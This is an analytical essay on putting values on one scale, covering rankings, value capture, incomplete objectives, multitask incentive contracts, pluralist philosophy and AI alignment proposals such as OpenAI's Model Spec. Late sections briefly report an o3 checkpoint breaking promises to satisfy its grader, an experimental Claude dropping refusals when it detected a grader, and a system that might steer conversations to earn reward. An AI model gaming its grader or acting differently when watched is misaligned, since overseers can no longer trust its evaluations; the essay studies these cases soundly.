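Commensuration means putting different things on a common scale. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, take the term from a 1998 article by Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens. Mennicken and Espeland point out that measures often circulate far from where people produced them. For example, someone may count their steps out of curiosity, and an insurer may later use the data to estimate their risk of illness.

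Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder studied a ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report. The schools had different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers or academics, and others served poor communities. Espeland explains in Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021), *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, that the magazine chose a single formula for all of them.

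Suppose such a formula gives a weight of 60% to new students' test scores and 40% to graduates' employment, both out of 100. A school that recruits from poor local families might score 60 and 80, for a total of 68. If it replaced some of those students with higher-scoring applicants from elsewhere and raised its test-score figure to 75, its total would rise to 77. Doubling the free legal help it gives its neighbours would not change the total. The weights also make a two-point gain in test scores count as much as a three-point gain in employment.

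Many deans doubted that the ranking measured quality, but they could not ignore it. Applicants used it to choose schools, and their test scores then affected the next ranking. Some administrators knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers. A school could also fall without getting worse, because others had improved their figures. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools with distinctive missions eventually gave them up. Interviews can't establish how much of this would have happened anyway, but some deans had worked in law schools before the rankings and could describe the change.

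### Value capture

The deans pursued a number they did not believe in because other people cared about it. Many applicants seem to have gone further and made the ranking their own goal. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) gives that name to a three-part process. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or technology then presents a simpler version of those values, usually a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions, and they do not adapt it to their own circumstances.

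Nguyen describes a couple who went on holiday to Europe with a friend and wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than friendship.

Whole governments can behave this way. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it also published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Ordinary incentives are therefore a less likely explanation, but politicians may still have wanted the good publicity.

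A person can also be captured by a measure without noticing. An academic may sincerely say that she values truth and understanding, yet judge each of her papers by its citation count and decide what to write next on the same basis.

Nguyen objects that ready-made values may not suit the people who adopt them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to master harder and harder climbs, the usual measure of progress, and was miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead and enjoyed himself. Someone who keeps the standard measure whatever happens can't make that kind of adjustment.

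He does not think value capture is always wrong. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want its scores to motivate them, and a simple goal may do them more good than a subtle one they never act on. He also excludes cases in which people stay in control of the measure. For example, a woman who wants to feel healthier might aim for a certain number of steps for a few months, then ask whether she feels better and change the goal if she doesn't.

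### Objectives that omit something valuable

A computer program given too simple an objective has no richer values to guide it, and it may pursue that objective much harder than a person would. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this is certain to produce a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is always better, but every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

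Their first result is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could use some of the resources that support it to raise an attribute in its objective.

That state need not be terrible, because the floor may be tolerable. The second result gives the conditions under which it is. Choose any level of true value u, however low. The machine will eventually push true value down to u or below if

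- the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact for every u, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u, and
- at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Compactness is essential because, without it, a machine could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

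Suppose a home care aide has 100 minutes to divide between tasks that an app logs (a) and attention to the client that it doesn't log (b). The true value of the visit is √a + √b, so each extra minute of either adds less than the one before. An even split gives √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. If the agency rewards only logged tasks and the aide spends the whole visit on them, the value is √100 + 0 = 10.

The agency loses 29% of the value and can't lose more, because attention can't fall below zero. The result is very different if the true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm.

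| Minutes of attention (b) | Value as √a + √b | Value as ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | −4.6 |

In the last column, the value falls without limit as attention approaches zero. (The theorem covers this case if the attributes are ln a and ln b, and the floor on ln b can then be as low as one likes.) The square root might suit a friendly conversation, which a client would miss but can do without, while the logarithm better fits something essential, such as checking that the client can breathe properly. The size of the damage therefore depends on what the measure omits, which can't be learned from the measure itself.

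### Paying for measurable work

Economists had already studied this problem in contracts between people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared designing an AI system to drafting a contract, since both require turning a goal into terms that never fully express it. An employer who knows this can reward the measurable part of a job less.

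The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, calculated how much less. One of their examples is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which it does not. If the test has no measurement error, their formula for the best rate of pay per unit of effort on basic skills reduces to

pay rate = B₁ − kB₂

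B₁ is the value to the school of an extra unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit on creative thinking. k is how much effort the teacher takes away from creative thinking for each unit she adds to basic skills.

Suppose B₁ is £10 and B₂ is £8. If the two kinds of work don't compete, k is zero and the school should pay £10. If k is 0.5, each extra unit of work on basic skills costs the school £4 of creative thinking, so the best rate falls to £6. At k = 1.25, the best rate is zero. If the two kinds of work support each other and k is −0.5, it rises to £14. If the teacher dislikes risk, measurement error brings these rates closer to zero, because it makes the bonus depend partly on luck.

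Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage can be best even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. If the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed will draw all of that effort into speed. The result holds only if the builder would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed wage would get the owner very little.

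Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on whether electronics companies used their own sales staff or independent agents. The best predictor was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Where measurement was difficult, companies tended to employ their own staff, and the theory predicts that employees' pay depends less on commission than agents' pay does. The pattern is a correlation, and companies may have had other reasons for their choice.

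### When a narrow measure does little harm

These results depend on the measured and unmeasured goods competing with each other. Suppose the home care aide talks to the client while bathing and dressing her, so that every logged minute also provides half a minute of attention. The value of the visit is then √a + √(b + a/2). An even split gives √50 + √75 ≈ 15.7, but spending the whole visit on logged tasks gives √100 + √50 ≈ 17.1. The agency now gets the best result by rewarding only what it logs. OpenAI's experiment with health conversations may be a real example, since rewarding honesty and caution there also improved the model's behaviour on most tests of other subjects.

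A narrow measure can also help if nobody pursues it too far. If the aide in the original example starts with only 10 minutes of logged tasks, the visit is worth 12.6. A mild reward that raises the logged time to 50 minutes increases the visit's value to 14.1, and the value stays above 12.6 until logged time passes 90 minutes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls. A company that stopped testing during the rise would conclude that its objective was good.

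Employers can use stronger rewards when they have another way to protect what the measure omits. Contracts for commercial buildings often include payments for finishing on time or penalties for finishing late, but contracts for home renovation rarely do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They acknowledge that it may instead be because homeowners often change their plans, which would make a deadline hard to enforce. They also observe that factories which pay by the piece tend to inspect the work carefully.

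Ownership, like inspection, can discourage neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the building or drives away regular customers reduces the value of her own business, so the company can safely give her a strong incentive to sell more. Where tasks are separable, an employer can also assign them to different people. One teacher might teach basic skills and be paid by results, while another teaches creative thinking for a fixed salary.

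The remaining safeguard is to change the objective as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an incomplete objective will increase true value, at least for a while, if it includes the attributes on which extra resources currently do the most good. When the aide spends 10 minutes on logged tasks and 90 on attention, another minute of tasks adds about 0.16 to the value of the visit and another minute of attention adds only 0.05, so rewarding tasks makes sense. At 50 minutes each, an extra minute of either adds the same value, and the agency should stop rewarding tasks.

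The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise its objective, and that it lets them revise it. Revision has worked at least once, when researchers and the maker of the medical spending model greatly reduced its racial bias by adding patients' health to the target. They could do this because they had records of illness to compare with the scores. The home care agency would have to ask its clients how much attention they were getting, since its app records only the tasks.

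## Whether one measure of value can serve every domain

Some philosophers think that no single measure could serve every domain, because things are valuable in different ways. Their opponents reply that people have to choose between unlike things anyway, and will choose better with a common scale. Researchers who write standards for AI models have now taken up the same dispute.

### Different ways of valuing

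Anderson (1993) argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that goods differ in how people should value them, as well as in how much. People use a hammer, love a child, respect a colleague and admire a painting. To use a thing, in Anderson's sense, is to treat it purely as a means to one's own ends, so that anything else that does the job can replace it. It is sensible to swap a hammer for a better one, but a parent who would swap a child for a better-behaved one has misunderstood what it is to have a child, and putting a higher price on the child would not correct the mistake.

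Markets suit goods that people properly value for their use. Anderson (1990), in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, examines goods that markets have taken over from other institutions. Under market norms, she writes, people deal with one another impersonally, look after their own interests and keep what they buy for themselves. Sellers respond to what buyers want without asking why they want it, and dissatisfied buyers leave instead of arguing. These norms work well for a café, but parents who leave a school because they dislike its history lessons are no longer there to argue about what the town's children should learn.

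Anderson also rejects cost-benefit analysis as a general guide to public decisions. Suppose workers accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year for £200 more in pay. An agency may infer that a life is worth £200 × 10,000, or £2 million, and use that figure to decide whether to require cleaner air. Anderson objects that a worker may take a dangerous job because she has children to feed. Her wage reflects her obligations and lack of alternatives, so it is poor evidence of how much risk she thinks a factory may impose on her neighbours.

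Anderson's theory is less helpful to an official who has to decide how clean the air should be. It requires that a decision express proper respect for the people it affects. That requirement rules out ignoring a poor district because its residents would pay little for clean air, but several different pollution limits could satisfy it.

Anderson and the philosopher Michael Sandel make a separate claim that market reasoning corrodes other values when it spreads beyond certain domains (Qizilbash 2019). The research on late parents and blood donors gives this claim only mixed support. Anderson's claim about proper valuing doesn't depend on that research, since a price could misrepresent a good without changing anyone's behaviour.

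### Narrower grounds for limiting markets

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued in 1987 that some things, such as a person's body or home, are so closely tied to who the person is that treating them as ordinary goods damages the person. She called the choice of whether to ban their sale a double bind. Banning paid surrogacy, for example, takes a source of income away from poor women, but permitting it may encourage people to see women's bodies as goods. Her usual answer was to let people trade such things under rules that protect what is personal about them, as when a tenant pays rent but the landlord can't freely evict her.

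In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz gives four signs of a harmful market: people don't understand what they are agreeing to, one side is desperate, the trade does terrible harm to individuals, or it undermines citizens' standing as equals. Her argument doesn't depend on a theory of what goods mean. A kidney market in a poor country may show all four signs. In principle, a government could weaken the objection by informing sellers and reducing poverty, which would remove some of these problems.

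Satz's grounds are easier to check than Anderson's, but they cover fewer cases. If a rich and well-informed man pays someone to be his friend, none of her four signs has to be present. Anderson can explain what has gone wrong, because friends value each other for themselves and the man has bought only company.

### Who decides what a good means

Walzer's spheres depend on a society's shared understandings of its goods. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and thought these understandings could not support the theory. Some Americans think everyone should have equal medical care, while others think the state should guarantee a minimum and let people buy more. If they share no understanding of what medicine is for, Walzer's method gives no answer in the cases where people want one.

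Dworkin also objected that Walzer's theory would seem to make it just for priests in a caste society to have the best of everything, if everyone there accepted that they should. He thought that a theory of justice must let people criticise their own conventions.

Walzer replied, also in The New York Review of Books, that nobody can distribute goods fairly without knowing what they mean to the people who make and value them. His book gives the example of medieval Christians, who provided churches and priests for everyone but left most medical care to private means because they thought the cure of souls mattered more than the cure of bodies. Someone who judged them only by their hospitals would overlook the spiritual care they had tried to provide for everyone.

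Walzer also wrote that when people dispute a meaning, a just society gives them institutions in which to argue and decide. He doubted that people at the bottom of a caste system usually accept it, and their anger would be evidence that the understanding was never shared. Both points help his theory, but they change it by making the result depend on fair procedures and on people's freedom to object. Walzer then needs a reason to value those procedures and that freedom even in societies that don't.

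Other critics doubted the spheres themselves. *The Limits of Complex Equality* (Mullenix, 1984) argued that the idea of autonomous spheres was too weak to support much theory, and that Walzer had no clear method for resolving conflicts in a diverse society. One of Walzer's cases shows the difficulty. In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town near Chicago for his workers and ran it as his property. Walzer said that Pullman had used money to buy political power, since a town is a community that its residents should govern. He then extended the argument to large firms, but many people regard those as property. Appealing to the border between money and politics can't settle this disagreement, which is about where that border lies.

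Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, objected to Walzer's claim that separate spheres amount to a kind of equality, and called the result "a very weak brew". Suppose one woman earns the most money, wins the election and gets the best job, each by the principle of its own sphere. She has not used success in one sphere to gain advantage in another, yet she is ahead of her neighbours in all three. Walzer predicted that such people would be rare because talents differ, but keeping the spheres separate does not guarantee this.

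Dworkin later argued that values such as liberty and equality support one another when people understand them correctly. That view is often called monist, but it doesn't provide a common scale for measuring values. A judge who thinks liberty and equality never truly conflict still has to work out what each requires and can't do that by adding up units.

### The case for a common scale

Governments compare unlike things whenever they set a budget. Suppose a road programme saves one life for every £4 million and a vaccination programme saves one for every £1 million. Moving £4 million from roads to vaccines would save four lives instead of one, but an official who refuses to put lives and money on one scale may never notice. Comparing vaccines with theatres is harder, but the budget will still imply some rate of exchange between them, and citizens can challenge that rate more easily if the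 government states it. This is a strong argument for making trade-offs explicit, but it doesn't prove that the rate measures how much a theatre is really worth, or that it would still be right next year.

Pluralists reply that some options have no ranking. A graduate with offers from an orchestra and from a law firm that would pay her £40,000 might think neither is better. If the two careers were exactly equal, raising the law firm's offer to £40,500 should decide the matter, yet many people in her position would still be torn. This suggests that neither career is better and that they aren't equal either. A monist can answer that one of them is better but she doesn't know which.

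Monists also warn that someone with gaps in her ranking can lose money. The graduate might give up the law job at £40,500 for the orchestra, then give up the orchestra for the law job at £40,000. Each swap seems acceptable to her, but together they cost her £500. She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a rational agent does not need to rank everything on one scale.

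The economist John Harsanyi gave the common scale its best-known mathematical support in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them. Suppose that a planner's preferences satisfy the axioms too, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the planner prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum:

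U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The result is impressive because its assumptions seem mild, but it does not specify the weights. Suppose a town must turn an empty building into a clinic or a theatre.

| | Clinic | Theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Total if Bob's weight is 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Multiplying all Bob's numbers by 1.5 would represent the same preferences, so we can't tell from his choices alone which total is right. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal because an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But that person must still compare Bob's gain with Ann's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any such comparison needs a further moral justification.

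### One standard with many rules

A monist can accept different rules for different settings. The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed a two-level version of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. People follow firm rules and habits at the everyday level. At the critical level, they ask which rules would do the most good, and use that test when rules conflict or circumstances are new.

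Suppose a doctor considers breaking confidentiality in 100 cases. In ten of them, telling someone would prevent harm worth 20 units of welfare each. Judging case by case, she breaks confidence 25 times, including in eight of those ten cases. The eight good decisions gain 160 units. If each of the 17 mistakes loses 12 units by damaging trust, the total loss is 204. She would do better by the utilitarian's own measure if she kept every confidence. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian could advise parents not to calculate the value of an hour with their child, and a day-care manager not to introduce a small fine.

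The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this kind of defence gives people the wrong reasons. A man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning should save his wife because she is his wife. If he also reflects that a rule allowing husbands to do this has good results, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Hare can reply that the best rule would train husbands not to have this thought, but he then has to accept that people often do the most good by not thinking about what makes their acts right. Many readers find that hard to believe about love.

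Two-level thinking separates a standard of rightness from a procedure for making decisions. Someone who believes that only welfare matters has no reason to defend Arkansas's use of care groups or a hospital's use of predicted spending, since both were decision procedures that served welfare poorly. These failures therefore count much more against narrow proxies than against the idea of one ultimate good.

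### What people may give, they may sell

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. Nobody may possess child pornography or give it away, so the market isn't what makes selling it wrong. A person may give a kidney to a stranger, so in their view a person may also sell one.

Brennan and Jaworski reply to Anderson that the meaning of a payment is a convention. In the early nineteenth century many Americans thought life insurance put a shameful price on death, but within decades people saw it as a way of looking after a family. Brennan and Jaworski think people should revise the convention against selling kidneys if it leaves patients to die. They add that sellers and governments can change how a market works, for example by paying kidney donors in scholarships or letting an agency distribute the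 organs by need.

That reply is persuasive about symbols but less so about effects on other people. Satz draws on research in India suggesting that where people can sell their kidneys, moneylenders may treat them as security for loans. A woman who never wants to sell a kidney is then worse off because she has the option. Donating kidneys doesn't have this effect. Brennan and Jaworski can say that the state should regulate the lenders, which is a fair answer where the state is able to do so.

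A judge is a harder case for Brennan and Jaworski's principle, because she may acquit a defendant for free but not for money. They can explain this by her duty to decide on the evidence, which she would break by taking a bribe. But that duty comes from her role, so the principle applies only after someone has settled what each role requires.

### Proposals for AI

AI developers often train a language model on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow jobs such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort they would give up to save an hour. They object to treating that reward as a measure of what is good for someone overall. A rater who marks how well an answer follows instructions judges only whether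 the answer is good of its kind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits it may not know what the user wants and helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is best. It also respects the values behind a request, and may refuse to harm others. Negotiation can give a different result from counting preferences. If most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, counting preferences would favour building it, but a negotiated standard might let copyright holders veto it.

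In a related theory, what counts as appropriate behavior depends on context. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues observe in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that a comedy-writing assistant should not behave like a customer-service representative. They think societies hold together without shared goals because people have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), they add that people mostly decide how to act by asking what someone like them does in such a situation. On this account, nobody needs an inner scale of reward. They hold that utility theories can explain the same facts, but prefer their own theory because it is simpler.

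The 2024 paper gives the example of a robot that must throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Researchers once expected to have to write such common sense into a reward, but a language model can be told to act as a human cleaner would. This made the problem look easier than it does now. The paper described the most powerful systems as products of imitation, but companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke promises in order to satisfy its grader, so a model's ability to identify appropriate behaviour may not be enough to make it behave appropriately.

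*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to institutions. An app records a user's wish for meaningful connection as engagement, the app's owner records it as daily active users, and investors record it as quarterly revenue. Each step loses some of what the user wanted. The paper therefore proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions that keep the reasons behind a value and distinguish it from an impulse or an addiction. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the opposite, a list of preferences records only the disagreement. A thick model would also record that one group cares about finding the truth and the other about people's safety, which would give them something to discuss. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

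### Mixed roles and bad norms

A general assistant often changes roles within one conversation. A nurse might ask it to rearrange her shifts, mention that she takes a sedative after night work, and then ask for a joke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss using a separate reward for each context, but they warn that a system might then try to change the context. If chatting earns an average reward of 0.9 and medical advice 0.6, the system gains by steering the conversation away from the sedative. They think separate rewards may be adequate for limited systems, but for general ones they rely on the ideal of a good assistant. That ideal is still one broad standard for every subject, and it doesn't settle how strongly to warn the nurse about the sedative.

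Leibo and colleagues deal with this case more easily because they expect people to belong to several contexts at once. But a model must then recognise which context matters most, which is difficult. The experimental version of Claude that dropped its usual refusals when it saw an obvious grader got this wrong.

Some local norms are bad. Suppose supervisors at a warehouse routinely leave minor injuries out of the safety log, and one of them asks an assistant to write up the week in the usual way. A model that follows common practice will leave the injuries out. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared norms can stabilise bad behaviour, which is a small-scale version of Dworkin's objection about caste. Role-specific standards would give the injured workers a say, but someone has to decide whose agreement counts and what the assistant should do until those people agree. Edelman and colleagues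 have perhaps the best answer. The log exists to prevent injuries, so a model that represented this purpose could detect that the usual practice defeats it. But the model would have to identify the purpose correctly, and the supervisor may describe a different one.

Roles can also conflict when each has a good standard. Suppose a pupil tells her school's tutoring chatbot that she has stopped eating and asks it to keep this secret. A confidant would keep the secret, but a member of staff would report it. Human teachers usually follow child-protection rules, which come from outside both roles and take priority over them. An AI system needs similar rules. This gives the monists some support, although a priority rule can resolve the conflict without measuring secrecy and safety in the same units.

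### Five values in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, begins from general values instead of roles. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI said it had reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the Spec now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" because people use it in so many ways. OpenAI has thus moved away from the single role on which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their ideal.

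The five values don't form a single measure, since the Spec doesn't set how much of one to give up for another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), calls them good values that are "frequently in conflict". OpenAI handles many conflicts through a chain of command, in which it sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. When a developer and a user disagree, the model therefore checks who has authority before considering which result would be better.

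OpenAI's Model Spec places local standards under its general values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. In an example described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model should mention only dietary restrictions. The Spec calls this respect for "contextual integrity", a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who drew on Walzer. In her theory, information remains subject to the rules of the setting in which someone shared it. The Spec thus resembles Hare's scheme, but it places several values above local standards instead of one.

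General values also give the model a reason to resist a bad instruction. In another of Clubic's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. The same commitment to honesty would count against leaving injuries out of the warehouse log. But the injured workers are outside the chain of command, so their protection depends entirely on how the model interprets harm, honesty and care.

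Edelman and colleagues had named an earlier Model Spec as an example of values written as plain text, which leaves a model to work out what they mean in a new case. The new version gives more of the reasons for its rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so their behaviour is not a fair test of whether five general values are enough.

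In one of the more difficult examples, a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check with her and order it if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking. Mowshowitz would let her bind herself more firmly, so that overriding her earlier request took real effort. Faithfulness to her intent and respect for her agency could each support either rule, depending on whether her earlier decision or her current wish counts for more.
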